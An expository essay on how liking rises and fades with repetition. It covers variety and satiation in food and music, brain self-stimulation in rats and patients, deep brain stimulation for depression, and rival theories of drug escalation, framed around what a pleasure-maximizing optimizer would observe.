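When liking rises and then falls with repeated exposure, the curve is shaped like an upside-down U. The usual explanation is that familiarity makes a stimulus easier to follow, but most of this gain comes early, whereas boredom builds more slowly and keeps building. Liking rises as long as another exposure adds more familiarity than boredom. This would explain why streaming listeners' interest rose at first for new tracks but not for classic albums. It also fits the steady rise in Madison and Schiölde's experiment, where boredom had time to fade between hearings. However, because the explanation can fit a rise, a fall or both, it is only really tested if someone predicts the peak in advance.

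Because of the inverted U, a music service that never repeats anything misses the increase in liking that comes with familiarity. A service that drops a song after one lukewarm rating will also lose songs that listeners would have come to love.

### Rotation and the supply of new things

Some pleasures recover with rest, so a supplier can sustain them by rotating a fixed set of items. If a song recovers within a week, a service with enough songs to leave a week between plays needs no new ones. *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues, 2021) proves that cycling through the items gives the most total pleasure when all of them fade and recover in the same way. Other pleasures depend on not knowing what comes next. A detective story does not recover while the reader remembers who did it, so the supplier has to keep finding new stories.

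Foods that people tire of mostly regain their appeal, but at very different speeds. Rolls describes research from the 1950s on military rations in which canned meats, which people had not much liked to begin with, became very unpalatable with repetition and stayed disliked for three to six months. Desserts, bread, dairy products and coffee did not lose their appeal. Later work suggested that people strongly desire main dishes such as meat or shellfish after about three months without them, but may not want them at all the day after eating them. On those figures, a cook who serves one main dish a day would need about 90 different dishes for each to regain its full appeal, but could serve the same bread every day.

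Choice can make up for some of the missing variety. A three-day menu people planned themselves satisfied them as well as a six-day menu planned by someone else. Without variety or choice, liking may stay low. In *Long-term sensory-specific satiety*, Rolls and de Waal (1985) found lasting sensory-specific satiety among refugees in an Ethiopian camp who had been eating the same three foods.

A small set of foods can also keep intake high for some time, without new ones being added. In an experiment that Barbara Rolls recalled in her interview with Hetherington, rats that could choose between ordinary chow, crackers, cookies and chocolate ate more than rats that had chow with only one of the treats. The difference lasted all seven weeks, and the rats with more choice gained more weight. However, the experiment measured intake, not liking. Habituation also tends to speed up after several rounds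 of recovery, so seven weeks is too short to show whether a fixed rotation works indefinitely.

An endless supply of new things can also fail because boredom spreads to similar things. Students who had eaten sausages also liked chicken less. Rolls found that orange gelatin reduced liking for raspberry gelatin, and tomato soup reduced liking for consommé. A catalogue of a million songs may therefore contain much less variety than its size suggests if most of the songs sound alike. Once a listener has tired of a whole style, the supplier has to look outside it and may offer something more extreme only because it is different. Whether that happens depends on what else is available, since a quiet piano piece may be just as different as a louder version of the same song.

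Novelty can also renew sexual interest. A male rat that has mated with one female until he stops will often start again if an unfamiliar receptive female appears, which biologists call the Coolidge effect. This is weak evidence about people, because the experiments measure mating, which shows renewed wanting but not how much pleasure the animal feels, and they usually last hours, whereas human relationships last years. The closest human evidence comes mainly from laboratory studies in which sexual arousal declines when people see the same erotic material repeatedly and recovers when they see something new. These studies show that people habituate to pictures and films, but they don't show that people need new partners to stay satisfied.

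Novelty can replace a stronger stimulus, but it does not necessarily limit consumption. In the 2023 experiments on women's lunches, *Variety and portion size combine to increase food intake* found that the women ate more at the varied meals, although their liking for the food fell no more than usual, and fell less than usual when the dishes were served one after another. A restaurant that looked only at its customers' ratings would not notice that they were eating more.

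## Electrical stimulation of the brain: reward without tolerance?

Food, songs and films reach the brain through the senses, and liking for them could fade at any point along the way. An electrode bypasses the senses by sending current directly to nerve cells that normally respond to rewards. If animals work for that current for months without needing more of it, perhaps people tire of the things that please them without losing their capacity for pleasure. An optimizer that could act on the brain directly would then have no reason to escalate the stimulation.

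The psychologist James Olds discovered by accident that electrical stimulation of the brain could be rewarding. He was new to brain surgery and was aiming for a rat's midbrain, but the electrode ended up in its forebrain, according to *Ingestive Classics*, published by the Society for the Study of Ingestive Behavior. The rat kept returning to the place where it had received the current (Pallikaras and Shizgal, 2022, *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*). Olds and his colleague Peter Milner then let rats switch on the current themselves, a behaviour researchers call intracranial self-stimulation, and published the results in 1954.

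In *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, Olds (1958) fixed a pair of silver wires to each rat's skull, with their bare tips deep in its brain. Whenever the rat stepped on a pedal, a weak current flowed for up to half a second. To get more, the rat had to let go and press again. Rats that got no current stepped on the pedal about 25 times in the first hour, mostly by accident, and about five times an hour or less after that. Rats that found the current rewarding pressed at least 200 times in the first hour, and those with the electrode at the back of the hypothalamus often pressed 5,000 times an hour. Well-fed rats would cross an electrified grid to reach the pedal, even when the shocks were more painful than rats deprived of food for a day would bear for a meal.

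### Months of pressing

Rats given the pedal for an hour a day usually pressed at the same rate throughout the hour, and for as many months as Olds tested them. One rat with access for 48 hours pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Valenstein and Beer (1964), in *Continuous Opportunity for Reinforcing Brain Stimulation*, extended the test to weeks. One of their rats had continuous access for 20 days and averaged 29.2 presses a minute, about 840,000 in all, with no sign of stopping.

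Whether a rat satiates seems to depend on where the electrode is. A rat with an electrode in the septal area, part of the forebrain, pressed the lever 1,000 times a day whether it had access for one hour or all day. Olds regarded this as true satiation, and he saw nothing like it with electrodes in the hypothalamus.

In *On the neural computation of utility*, Shizgal suggests why the current might escape satiation. When a rat drinks sugar water, its senses identify the drink, and the state of its body affects how much another mouthful is worth. The current mimics only the brain's signal that something valuable has arrived. No food reaches the stomach, so fullness doesn't reduce the value of the next dose. Rats have given up their only meal of the day to keep pressing for the current.

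Rats that press a lever at a constant rate might still want more current but have no way to get it. Stein and Ray (1959), in *Self-Regulation of Brain-Stimulating Current Intensity in the Rat*, gave rats control over the strength. Each press on either of two levers delivered a brief burst of current, but one lever also raised the current slightly and the other lowered it. The rats switched between levers and kept the current at a preferred level, rather than staying at the lever that raised it. In Stein and Ray's chart of two rats, the current stays within fairly narrow bounds for six hours in one rat and four hours in the other. These periods are too short to rule out a rise over weeks, but the results show that an animal in control of a rewarding current may stop well short of the maximum.

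### Press rates, thresholds and curves

Press rate is a poor measure of reward, so the rats' endurance is weaker evidence against tolerance than it looks. At one forebrain site, Olds's rats started pressing about 500 times an hour once the current reached 10 microamperes (millionths of an ampere), and pressed no faster at 150. A rat receiving the stronger current could therefore have lost most of its sensitivity without slowing down. Current can also make an animal more active without being more rewarding. Atrens, Sinden and Hunt, in *Dissociating the determinants of self-stimulation*, found that when every response brought current, how vigorously the animals responded depended more on activity the current provoked than on reward.

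Later researchers therefore often measure the reward threshold, the weakest stimulation an animal will work for. *Hypocretin-1 receptors regulate the reinforcing and reward-enhancing effects of cocaine* describes a version in which a rat gets a free burst of current and then has 7.5 seconds to give a wheel a quarter-turn for an identical burst. The experimenter varies the current to find the level at which the rat stops responding. One small movement is enough, so the rat's speed and energy matter much less. A lower threshold means the brain is responding more strongly to reward. Addictive drugs lower the threshold, as *Fischer 344 and Lewis Rat Strains as a Model of Genetic Vulnerability* notes, although heavy use can later raise it.

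The curve-shift method varies the number of pulses per second. *Dorsal raphe stimulation relays a reward signal to the ventral tegmental area* reduced the frequency by about 11% from one 55-second trial to the next, until the rats earned very few rewards. The response rate plotted against frequency forms an S-shaped curve, and the measure of reward is the frequency at which the rat responds at half its top rate. A drug that only makes a rat clumsy should lower the top of the curve. A drug that weakens the reward should move the whole curve to the right, because the rat now needs more pulses for the same effect.

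Even a shift in the curve can be ambiguous, because a rat may also give up sooner if pressing has become more tiring or if resting has become more attractive. Breton, Mullett and colleagues (2013), in *Validation and extension of the reward-mountain model*, separate some of these possibilities by varying both the strength of the reward and how long the rat must hold down a lever to earn one burst.

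Their model also shows when a larger dose can overcome tolerance. In a simplified version, with an exponent of 2 chosen for illustration, reward as a share of its maximum is *F*² / (*F*² + *H*²), where *F* is the number of pulses per second and *H* is the number that produces half the maximum reward. In ordinary tolerance, the rat becomes less sensitive and *H* rises. If *H* rises from 100 to 200, 100 pulses a second give a fifth of the maximum instead of half, but 200 pulses restore the old effect. If the maximum itself falls by half, however, no number of pulses can raise the reward above half its old maximum. Escalation is also limited because the stimulated nerve cells cannot keep up with more than about 340 pulses a second.

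Olds's best evidence against tolerance is therefore one rat whose whole curve, including the sudden jump at 10 microamperes, looked the same every day for eight months, rather than the tireless pressing. Other responses in the brain may still have changed. Nakahara, Ishida and colleagues, in *Regional Differences in Desensitization of c-Fos Expression Following Repeated Self-Stimulation*, studied c-Fos, a protein that nerve cells produce after they have been active. Its response to the current weakened with repetition, but by different amounts in different regions.

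### Fading within seconds

The reward from brain stimulation can hold steady for months yet fade within a single long burst of current. These findings are compatible because each press of Olds's pedal gave a rat at most half a second of current, and the short break before the next press allowed a recovery that a long burst does not.

Many rats that learn to turn on a long burst of brain stimulation also learn to turn it off, and soon afterwards they turn it on again. When every response worked, Atrens and colleagues attributed this mainly to adaptation, in which the reward fades until the current is no longer worth keeping on and a pause restores it. But they also found signs of discomfort in maze tests. Stimulation at the front of the hypothalamus became unpleasant after five seconds. Even at the back, bursts of more than 10 seconds were less rewarding than much shorter ones.

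*Temporal characteristics of electrical self-stimulation reward* (1986) gave rats a choice between bursts of different lengths and frequencies. In long, high-frequency bursts, the early pulses contributed most of the reward. The paper attributes this to fatigue, in which nerve cells or the connections between them become less able to pass on signals. An optimizer could handle fatigue in much the same way as adaptation, by briefly stopping the current.

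Shizgal, by contrast, reports that rats will start a long burst and then ignore a second lever that would stop it, provided the experimenter chooses the site and settings carefully. If the experimenter interrupts the current, the rats rush to restart it. He thinks unpleasant side effects arise when the electrode also excites nerve cells unrelated to reward. The reward builds up during a burst and then levels off, sooner at higher frequencies. After that, rats value a longer burst no more than a shorter one of the same strength, so an optimizer that relied on their choices would gain nothing by making the bursts even longer.

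### Patients who controlled the current

Rats can't say whether the current feels good. In *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), the psychiatrist Robert Heath reported on two patients who could stimulate their own brains by pressing a button. They sometimes pressed at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. One often stimulated a site that seemed to bring a memory almost within reach. This frustrated him, and he kept pressing to try to complete it. Observers might have taken the same rate of pressing in a rat as evidence that the electrode had found a pleasure centre.

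*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Stimulation produced erotic sensations, and she came to use it compulsively. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* adds that doctors had implanted the electrode to relieve chronic pain and had given her a control for the current. She turned it almost to full power and spent whole days pressing the button. Over two years she lost interest in her husband and children and often neglected her hygiene. She continued despite episodes of irregular heartbeat and an open sore on the finger she used for the control.

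Portenoy and colleagues concluded that deep brain stimulation can be addictive. Their patient's use was clearly harmful and compulsive, but it is less clear that she developed tolerance, because she may have chosen a high setting as soon as she discovered that it felt best.

Nautilus also describes a 33-year-old man who visited a hospital in Tübingen, Germany, for a new stimulator battery. He had obsessive-compulsive disorder and severe anxiety, and electrodes in his nucleus accumbens had already eased his symptoms. While adjusting the new device, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked him to rate his feelings from 1 to 10. At 1 volt, his happiness was about 2 and his anxiety 8. At 2 volts, his happiness was 3 and his anxiety 6. At 4 volts, his happiness reached 10 and his anxiety vanished, and he compared the feeling to being high on drugs. At 5 volts,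 he called it "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety rose to 7.

The two men settled on 3 volts, which gave the patient roughly normal levels of happiness and anxiety. The next day he said he felt fine but asked to be a little happier in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, partly because he thought people need room for their moods to rise and fall with events. The patient accepted this, but he later stopped coming to appointments.

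One extra volt brought back the anxiety that the previous setting had removed, so an optimizer built on the assumption that more current always means more pleasure would have overshot. The ratings came from a single session, so they don't show whether the patient would still have rated 4 volts a 10 after a month. His request isn't evidence of tolerance either, since 3 volts had not stopped working. He may have found an ordinary mood disappointing after experiencing a 10.

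### Relief from depression

Unlike self-stimulation, deep brain stimulation for psychiatric illness usually delivers pulses continuously, from a battery under the skin, at a strength set by a doctor. One target for severe depression is the medial forebrain bundle, a pathway that rats stimulate with particular vigour. Stimulating it in patients can therefore test whether the effects of a constant current last.

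Small studies suggest that the benefits of deep brain stimulation can last. *A longitudinal study on deep brain stimulation of the medial forebrain bundle* followed six patients whose depression had not responded to other treatment. One withdrew, and after a year four of the other five had depression scores more than 70% lower. *White Matter Tracts Associated With Deep Brain Stimulation Targets* describes a trial in which the benefit remained stable for up to four years. However, a lasting benefit is evidence against tolerance only if doctors don't have to keep raising the current to maintain it.

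It is also hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from the current. In the study of six patients, average depression scores had already fallen by 28% after four weeks with the device implanted but switched off. The trials of this target listed by Dong, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *The Targets of Deep Brain Stimulation in the Treatment of Treatment‐Resistant Depression*, were all uncontrolled, and their results range from no response in two patients to a response in six out of seven. Pallikaras and Shizgal note that longer randomized trials have not yet found a clear difference between real and sham stimulation. They also cite case reports of patients who relapsed soon after the current stopped and recovered when it resumed, which would be hard to explain if the current did nothing.

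Overt pleasure is rare even when the treatment seems to help. *The Heart Asks Pleasure First* (Coenen, Schlaepfer and colleagues, 2022) draws on operations on more than 75 patients with depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder. During test stimulation, patients typically became more alert and motivated. Some began talking about things they would like to do, such as going on holiday with a spouse. Others disliked the sensation and compared it to having too much caffeine. That feeling ended when the test stopped and rarely, if ever, appeared during long-term treatment. These are informal observations by doctors who use the treatment, but they fit what researchers know about depression. Pallikaras and Shizgal report that depressed people generally rate sweet drinks as highly as other people do but are less willing to work for rewards. A treatment could therefore help them by restoring wanting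 without much change in liking.

Patients sometimes feel a burst of good mood when a doctor first switches on the current, but it fades. *Rapid effects of deep brain stimulation reactivation on symptoms and neuroendocrine parameters* (de Koning, Figee and colleagues, 2016) reports on 15 patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder who had electrodes near the nucleus accumbens. Starting stimulation often makes such patients elated for a few days, whereas the improvement in their illness comes more slowly and lasts. One patient turned the stimulator off every evening and on again every morning to bring back the early lift in mood, which also eased the patient's compulsions during the day. Like the breaks that made television more enjoyable, the nightly break restored the response without a stronger current.

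The patients' average score for obsessive-compulsive symptoms in the same study rose from 19.7 to 28.6 after a week without stimulation. Their depression and anxiety also became severe. Two hours after stimulation resumed, most had improved by more than half on their own ratings. They knew when the device was on, so expectation may explain some of this. The relapse could be withdrawal, but the return of the illness is enough to explain it, since the average score before treatment was even higher, at 33.1.

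### Would patients demand more current?

The neurologist Helen Mayberg, who published the first trial of deep brain stimulation for depression with the surgeon Andres Lozano in 2005, sees depression as active mental pain. Her treatment aims to relieve that pain by targeting a region she believes is overactive in depressed people. She told Nautilus that stimulating the reward system instead is naïve and would create "people who demand more and more current". The psychiatrist Thomas Schläpfer, who stimulates the medial forebrain bundle, considers loss of pleasure the central symptom of depression. He replied that none of the patients stimulated there had become hypomanic, that is, abnormally elated and overactive. The worst reaction he had seen to excessive current was a tingling sensation, as if the patient had drunk too much coffee.

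For Schläpfer's own target, the evidence mostly supports him. Coenen and colleagues describe the same caffeine-like effect, though Schläpfer is one of them. If too much current makes people jittery, they have little reason to ask for more. The results from the nucleus accumbens are less reassuring, since the man in Tübingen asked for an increase after one day at an acceptable setting. But stimulating this region does not always increase craving. *Rewiring reward in addiction* describes two people treated for methamphetamine addiction with electrodes there. One stayed off the drug for a year and a half, and his craving fell from 5 to 0 on a rating scale. The other relapsed after doctors reduced the current because of side effects, although one of the electrode's contacts had missed its target.

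Who controls the current may also matter. Portenoy's patient could give herself another burst whenever she liked, so each press could strengthen the habit of pressing. Depressed patients receive a steady current whatever they do, so Schläpfer's experience doesn't show what his patients would choose if they could control it themselves. Mayberg's warning also combines two predictions that would need different tests. Patients might ask for more because the old setting has stopped working, or because they have learned that a higher one feels better. So far, human cases provide some evidence that patients learn to prefer a higher setting, but little that the old one stops working.

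### Raising the baseline

In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), the British philosopher David Pearce argues that people can tire of almost anything they enjoy, but never of direct stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres. He concludes from this that the hedonic treadmill results from the way human brains currently respond to events, and that biotechnology could raise the level to which people return. He wants people's moods to keep responding to events within a much happier range, rather than have everyone spend their lives stimulating their own brains. An optimizer that raised the baseline in this way would not need to supply ever stronger pleasures.

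The rat experiments support this conclusion less than they first seem to. The stimulation stayed rewarding for months, but it came in half-second bursts with breaks in between. A permanently higher baseline is more like a burst that never ends, and in some experiments long bursts became less rewarding within seconds. Continuous stimulation for depression is a closer comparison. Its benefits appear to last for years, which is encouraging for Pearce. But those patients gained relief from illness, and the elation that sometimes came at the start soon faded. A rise from misery to an ordinary mood may also be easier to sustain than a rise from an ordinary mood to bliss.

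Pearce could reply that some people are naturally cheerful and stay that way without needing increasing doses of anything. Their existence suggests that a brain can sustain a better-than-average mood. The Australian panel study supports this only modestly, because people's pleasant feelings drifted over the years. It also covers only the ordinary range of happiness, so it can't show whether a much higher level would be stable.

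The main objection is that the electrodes may drive wanting more than liking. Olds observed that after the first burst, rats began sniffing and searching eagerly, as if something good were about to happen. Pallikaras and Shizgal describe the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp's view that the medial forebrain bundle is the core of a "seeking" system, which produces eager anticipation and is separate from the enjoyment that follows. Shizgal also warns against inferring pleasure from effort, because a brain signal may keep an action going without the animal being aware of it.

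Berridge and Valenstein (1991) tested more directly whether stimulation makes food more pleasant. They stimulated the hypothalamus in rats that would eat whenever the current was on, and recorded the animals' facial reactions to tastes. The current made the rats eat more but did not make them show more liking for sugar, which counts against the idea. The result doesn't show that the current itself felt neutral, since the facial test measures only the response to a taste.

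Some electrodes clearly produce pleasure. Portenoy's patient felt erotic sensations, and the man in Tübingen gave the highest possible rating. But neither case includes repeated ratings at a fixed setting over weeks or months. The rats that pressed for months could not report what they felt. To support Pearce's inference, researchers would need a person who keeps reporting the same pleasure from the same current long after the first day.

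## Rats given long access to drugs: intake rises as reward falls

Olds's rats pressed for months without needing a stronger current. Rats that press a lever for cocaine can be just as steady if they have the drug for only an hour or so a day. With six hours a day, they take more and more.

In a study published in 1998, Serge Ahmed and George Koob let 12 rats take cocaine for one hour a day and 12 others for six hours. Each lever press sent a small dose through a tube into the rat's vein. Earlier researchers had usually allowed three hours a day or less because they wanted intake to stay stable from day to day. According to *Addiction is a Reward Deficit and Stress Surfeit Disorder* (Koob, 2013), the short-access rats' intake did not change significantly. The long-access rats were taking significantly more by the fifth session than in the first, and their intake rose further over the remaining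 17 sessions.

In *Long-lasting increase in the set point for cocaine self-administration after escalation* (1999), Ahmed and Koob found that rats given cocaine for six hours a day (long access) increased their intake from day to day. They came to take 200% more in the first hour than rats given only one hour a day (short access). The extra time can't explain either result. After 22 sessions, the researchers varied the dose per injection from 31.25 to 250 micrograms. Both groups kept their total intake roughly constant across doses, but the long-access rats took nearly twice as much. When Ahmed and Koob cut the long-access rats back to one hour a day, the rats' intake fell very slowly and was still raised two months later.

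The two researchers called this a rise in the set point for cocaine, meaning the amount of drug a rat settles on, not a level of happiness. *Animal Models of Nicotine Exposure* argues that simple tolerance cannot explain the rise, because the dose-response curve moved upwards. The 1999 results alone don't show which explanation is right, because a rat that aims for a constant effect will also take twice as much at every dose if cocaine becomes half as potent. The two explanations predict different results only at doses so small that a tolerant rat would stop pressing for them.

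A better reason to doubt simple tolerance comes from tests in which each injection requires more presses than the last. Koob reports that long-access rats kept pressing for longer than short-access rats at every dose. If cocaine had merely become weaker for them, they should have given up sooner.

Other laboratories have repeated the cocaine result many times, and intake also escalates with long access to heroin, methamphetamine, amphetamine and, under some conditions, nicotine. Rats with 21-hour nicotine sessions took more only if breaks of 24 or 48 hours separated the sessions. Rats drink much more alcohol after researchers make them dependent by repeatedly exposing them to its vapour. Steady intake with short access is a less consistent finding. In *Incentive salience, not psychomotor sensitization or tolerance, drives escalation of cocaine self-administration* (2026), genetically varied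 rats were already taking more by their second short-access session, and escalated further after two weeks of long access.

### Reward thresholds rise before intake

If the rats took more cocaine because they had come to enjoy it more, their brains might have become more responsive to reward. Koob describes an experiment that tested this using the reward threshold, the weakest brain stimulation a rat will work for. Some rats had access to cocaine for six hours a day, some for one hour and some not at all. The researchers measured thresholds three hours after each session and again 17 to 22 hours after.

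Thresholds rose from session to session in the long-access rats but not in the others. They began rising before intake escalated, and the two increases were highly correlated. Thresholds also failed to return to normal before the next session, so the rats started each day less responsive to reward than the day before. Thresholds and intake similarly rose together in rats given six hours of methamphetamine or 23 hours of heroin a day, and in rats with long access to nicotine.

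These thresholds measure how rats responded to electric current hours after their last cocaine, not how much they enjoyed the cocaine. The order of events doesn't establish a cause either, because long-access rats had six times as long with the drug from the first long session, and this exposure could have raised their thresholds and their intake independently.

Experiments with corticotropin-releasing factor (CRF), a chemical messenger in the brain's stress response, offer better evidence of cause. Koob reports that drugs that block CRF reverse the rise in thresholds during withdrawal from nicotine and alcohol, and prevent the extra intake that comes with long access to cocaine, heroin or nicotine. One such drug reduced drinking in alcohol-dependent rats but not in nondependent rats.

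Robinson and Berridge dispute what the CRF results mean, arguing that blocking CRF might reduce drug-taking by weakening wanting as well as by relieving distress. Food also triggers CRF release in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, without any sign of distress. Stimulating CRF signals there or in the nucleus accumbens can make rats pursue rewards more eagerly, and rats seek out this stimulation.

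### Counter-reactions and sinking baselines

Richard Solomon and John Corbit proposed in their 1974 opponent-process theory that a pleasant response begins soon after a stimulus and depends on the stimulus's strength. The brain counters it with an unpleasant response that starts late and builds and fades slowly. A person's feeling at any moment is the balance of the two. With repetition, the unpleasant response becomes stronger and lasts longer.

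Suppose a drug produces 10 units of pleasure and a counter-reaction of 3. The user feels 7 while the drug is working and −3 after it wears off. If repeated use raises the counter-reaction to 8, the same dose gives 2, followed by −8. A larger dose that produces 16 units of pleasure would raise the feeling during use to 8, but it would also provoke a larger counter-reaction in future.

After a long enough break, the counter-reaction dies away and mood returns to normal. Koob and Michel Le Moal developed their theory of allostasis to explain what happens when the next dose arrives before then. Allostasis means "stability through change", because the body settles around a new operating level instead of returning to the old one. Koob describes two ways this can happen with drugs. Reward circuits become less responsive, and stress circuits, including those that use CRF, become active.

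If each dose lifted mood by 7 units, a new user would go from a normal mood of 0 to 7, but a heavy user whose baseline had sunk to −6 would reach only 1. The heavy user would then be taking the drug largely to escape feeling bad. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement, in which an action becomes more likely because it removes something unpleasant.

The rising thresholds fit this theory well, especially because they did not recover between sessions. But working for current may reflect more wanting than liking, so higher thresholds could mean that the rats wanted the current less but would have enjoyed it just as much.

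Robinson and Berridge accept that many people take drugs to relieve distress but doubt this is the main cause of addiction. They cite a study in which cocaine users had fairly mild and short-lived symptoms after stopping, with no lasting disturbance of mood over 28 days. People also relapse after withdrawal has ended. Koob replies that some changes to the reward system persist after detoxification. In rats, however, the raised thresholds he describes last up to about a week after drug use stops, whereas Ahmed and Koob's rats were still taking extra cocaine after two months. But those rats still received an hour of cocaine a day, which may have sustained some of the changes.

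### When wanting grows and liking doesn't

Robinson and Berridge's 1993 incentive-sensitization theory starts from the finding that repeated, intermittent drug use can make the brain's dopamine system more reactive, in some people much more than in others. Because dopamine drives wanting, a sensitized person feels a stronger urge when they encounter something associated with the drug, such as a pipe or a street corner, even if they enjoy the drug no more than before. The urge comes in bursts and depends on the setting. For example, flight attendants who smoke typically feel no craving during a long flight until landing approaches.

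The theory does not require liking to fall. Robinson and Berridge accept some blame for the opposite impression, because a diagram in their 1993 paper showed liking declining. They drew it that way to accommodate colleagues who took rising doses as a sign of fading pleasure. In their 2024 review, they say there is little evidence that drug liking usually declines in addiction, citing a ten-year study of drinkers. Those who developed alcohol use disorder reported increasing wanting, while their liking "remained high and stable".

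Doses can rise without pleasure fading. Robinson and Berridge point out that users may become tolerant to a drug's unpleasant or disabling effects, which would allow them to take more. A drinker who no longer feels sick after four glasses can drink a fifth without enjoying the first four any less.

Robinson and Berridge's best human evidence against withdrawal-based explanations comes from Parkinson's disease. Some patients take far more of their dopamine-raising medicine than doctors prescribe, and a few visit several neurologists to get it. Later studies found that these patients' craving can continue, or even intensify, just after a dose, though researchers had first assumed it occurred only when the medicine wore off. These patients did not necessarily like the medicine more than other patients did. Another type of Parkinson's medicine, which acts directly on dopamine receptors, gives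 up to 45% of patients strong new urges that sometimes develop into compulsive gambling, shopping or eating.

Wanting can also arise without any pleasure. In one experiment, researchers activated part of the amygdala whenever a rat came near a rod that gave mild electric shocks. Rats normally avoid such a rod after one or two shocks, but these rats kept touching it and climbed over a barrier to reach it, although the shocks apparently remained unpleasant. When the researchers paired the same stimulation with sugar or cocaine, the rats pursued whichever one it had accompanied and ignored the other. The experiment shows that intense wanting without liking is possible, but not that it is common in human addiction.

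Koob (2015), in *The dark side of emotion*, objects that there is little independent evidence separating wanting from liking. The experiments on rats' facial reactions make this hard to accept for tastes. His objection is stronger for injected drugs, since we can't tell from a rat's face how much it enjoys cocaine.

Researchers also disagree about which drugs the theory covers. Some critics argue that people and animals can use opioids without the dopamine system on which the theory relies. Robinson and Berridge (2026) acknowledge this controversy in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* but conclude that the theory does cover opioids.

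### Less cocaine, more effort

The amount of cocaine matters less than the long-access experiments suggest. Kawa, Allain and colleagues (2019) point out in *The transition to cocaine addiction* that most rat experiments keep the level of drug in the brain continuously high, whereas people tend to use cocaine in bouts. To imitate this, researchers interrupt the rats' access. *Dissociation Between Incubation of Cocaine Craving and Anxiety-Related Behaviors* describes a typical schedule of 12 five-minute periods of access separated by 25-minute breaks, which gives the rats only 60 minutes of access in six hours. They take most of their injections in the first minute of each period, so the level in the brain repeatedly rises and falls.

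*Incentive and dopamine sensitization produced by intermittent but not long access cocaine* compared intermittent access with long access. Rats with intermittent access consumed much less cocaine in total, but their motivation for it increased more. Such experiments typically measure motivation by reducing the dose per press in steps. A highly motivated rat presses more to keep up its intake. Rats with intermittent access were also more likely to start seeking cocaine again when they encountered a cue for it.

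The researchers then measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. A single injection released more dopamine in the intermittent-access rats than in the others, and the most motivated rats tended to show the largest response. Long-access and short-access rats did not differ. Kawa (2018) concluded in *The Importance of the Temporal Pattern of Drug Use in Addiction* that rats can develop addiction-like behaviour without consuming large amounts of cocaine. After prolonged intermittent access, females worked far harder for cocaine than males did.

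Allostasis does not easily explain why the rats that took less cocaine worked harder for it. The theory could still hold if each sharp drop in drug level causes a brief withdrawal and the effects of 12 drops a day add up. Measuring reward thresholds throughout intermittent access would help test this. If motivation grew while thresholds stayed normal, a falling reward baseline could not be the cause.

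The long-access results create a problem for incentive sensitization too. If sensitized dopamine release drives escalation, it should be visible in rats that are escalating. Robinson and Berridge reply that long access also causes sensitization, but that tolerance hides it for days or weeks, and they cite experiments that found it 30 days after drug use stopped. But if tolerance was hiding the sensitization while intake was climbing, it is hard to see how sensitized dopamine release could have caused the climb.

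The 2026 study of genetically varied rats attributed escalation under long access to incentive salience rather than tolerance. But it measured tolerance by how much a rat moved after a standard injection of cocaine. Some rats became more active over time and others less so. Movement and pleasure are different effects of the drug, so the study doesn't rule out a loss of liking.

The evidence on intermittent access is also less consistent than the cocaine comparison suggests. *Cocaine-induced plasticity, motivation, and cue responsivity do not differ* found that it made obesity-prone rats, but not obesity-resistant rats, willing to work harder for cocaine. *Dissociation of intake and incentive sensitization during intermittent- and continuous-access heroin self-administration* (2025) found that males with intermittent access took less heroin than males with four hours of continuous access but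 were about equally motivated. Females took similar amounts on both schedules, but those with intermittent access maintained their responding better as the dose fell. The experiment had no group with a single short period of continuous access, so it could not show how much either schedule had raised motivation. Robinson supervised Kawa's research and co-wrote the 2019 review, so some of the main evidence for incentive sensitization comes from the research group of one of the theory's authors.

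The rival theories may apply to different stages or patterns of use. Koob accepts that sensitized wanting may matter early on, before distress takes over. Robinson and Berridge think it still matters after decades of use. In rats, the evidence supports a loss of reward when use is heavy and nearly continuous, and a rise in wanting when use is intermittent. Which process matters more in a particular person probably depends on the drug and how they take it.

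### When rats can choose something else

In most of these experiments, a rat had a lever for a drug and little else to do. Ahmed (2012), in *The Science of Making Drug-Addicted Animals*, calls such research "a sort of reverse psychiatry", because it tries to make healthy animals addicted. He concludes that most rats are resilient to cocaine addiction. Most rats choose water sweetened with sugar or saccharin over cocaine, even after their cocaine intake has escalated. Most rats also choose time with another rat over heroin or methamphetamine.

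A sweet taste is immediate, while an injected drug takes a few seconds to act, and animals generally prefer rewards that come sooner. These choices therefore don't prove that sweet water is more pleasant than cocaine. But they show that how hard an animal works for a drug is a poor guide to how it ranks its pleasures. A rat may press a lever hundreds of times for cocaine when nothing else is available and still choose sugar when offered both.

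Most people who try addictive drugs don't become addicted either. Robinson and Berridge say that 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and that under 4% of patients who receive opioids for pain later use them problematically. Many people who misuse drugs when young stop by their 30s or 40s without treatment. These figures don't show that alternatives such as work or family are the reason, since the groups also differ in their genes, their reasons for taking the drug and their doses.

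Escalation can depend on the range of options an optimizer offers as well as on the stimulus. A supplier that offers only one product may see demand escalate and attribute this to its customers, when a second product might have stopped it. The supplier can test for this by adding alternatives. If people readily switch, their high use was partly due to a lack of anything better.

### What an optimizer would see

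Under opponent-process theory, an optimizer that tries to keep liking constant has to keep raising the dose, and each increase gains less because it strengthens the counter-reaction. Its records would show rising doses with flat or falling ratings of liking. Longer gaps between doses would help by giving the counter-reaction time to fade.

Allostasis makes the problem harder to notice because only some measures of mood reveal it. In the earlier example, the baseline sank from 0 to −6 while each dose still lifted mood by 7. An optimizer that measured only this lift would record 7 every time and detect no problem. Measuring mood at the peak would show a fall from 7 to 1. Measuring it between doses would show the sinking baseline itself, but a supplier has little reason to survey people when they aren't using its product.

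Incentive sensitization creates a different error. Suppose a customer's requests rise from five a day to fifteen while each one still brings 7 units of pleasure. An optimizer that used requests to measure liking would record a threefold rise in enjoyment and supply more of whatever had increased the requests. One that used honest ratings would record no improvement and have no reason to escalate, but it would also miss the growing compulsion, because the ratings don't measure how hard the customer finds it to stop.

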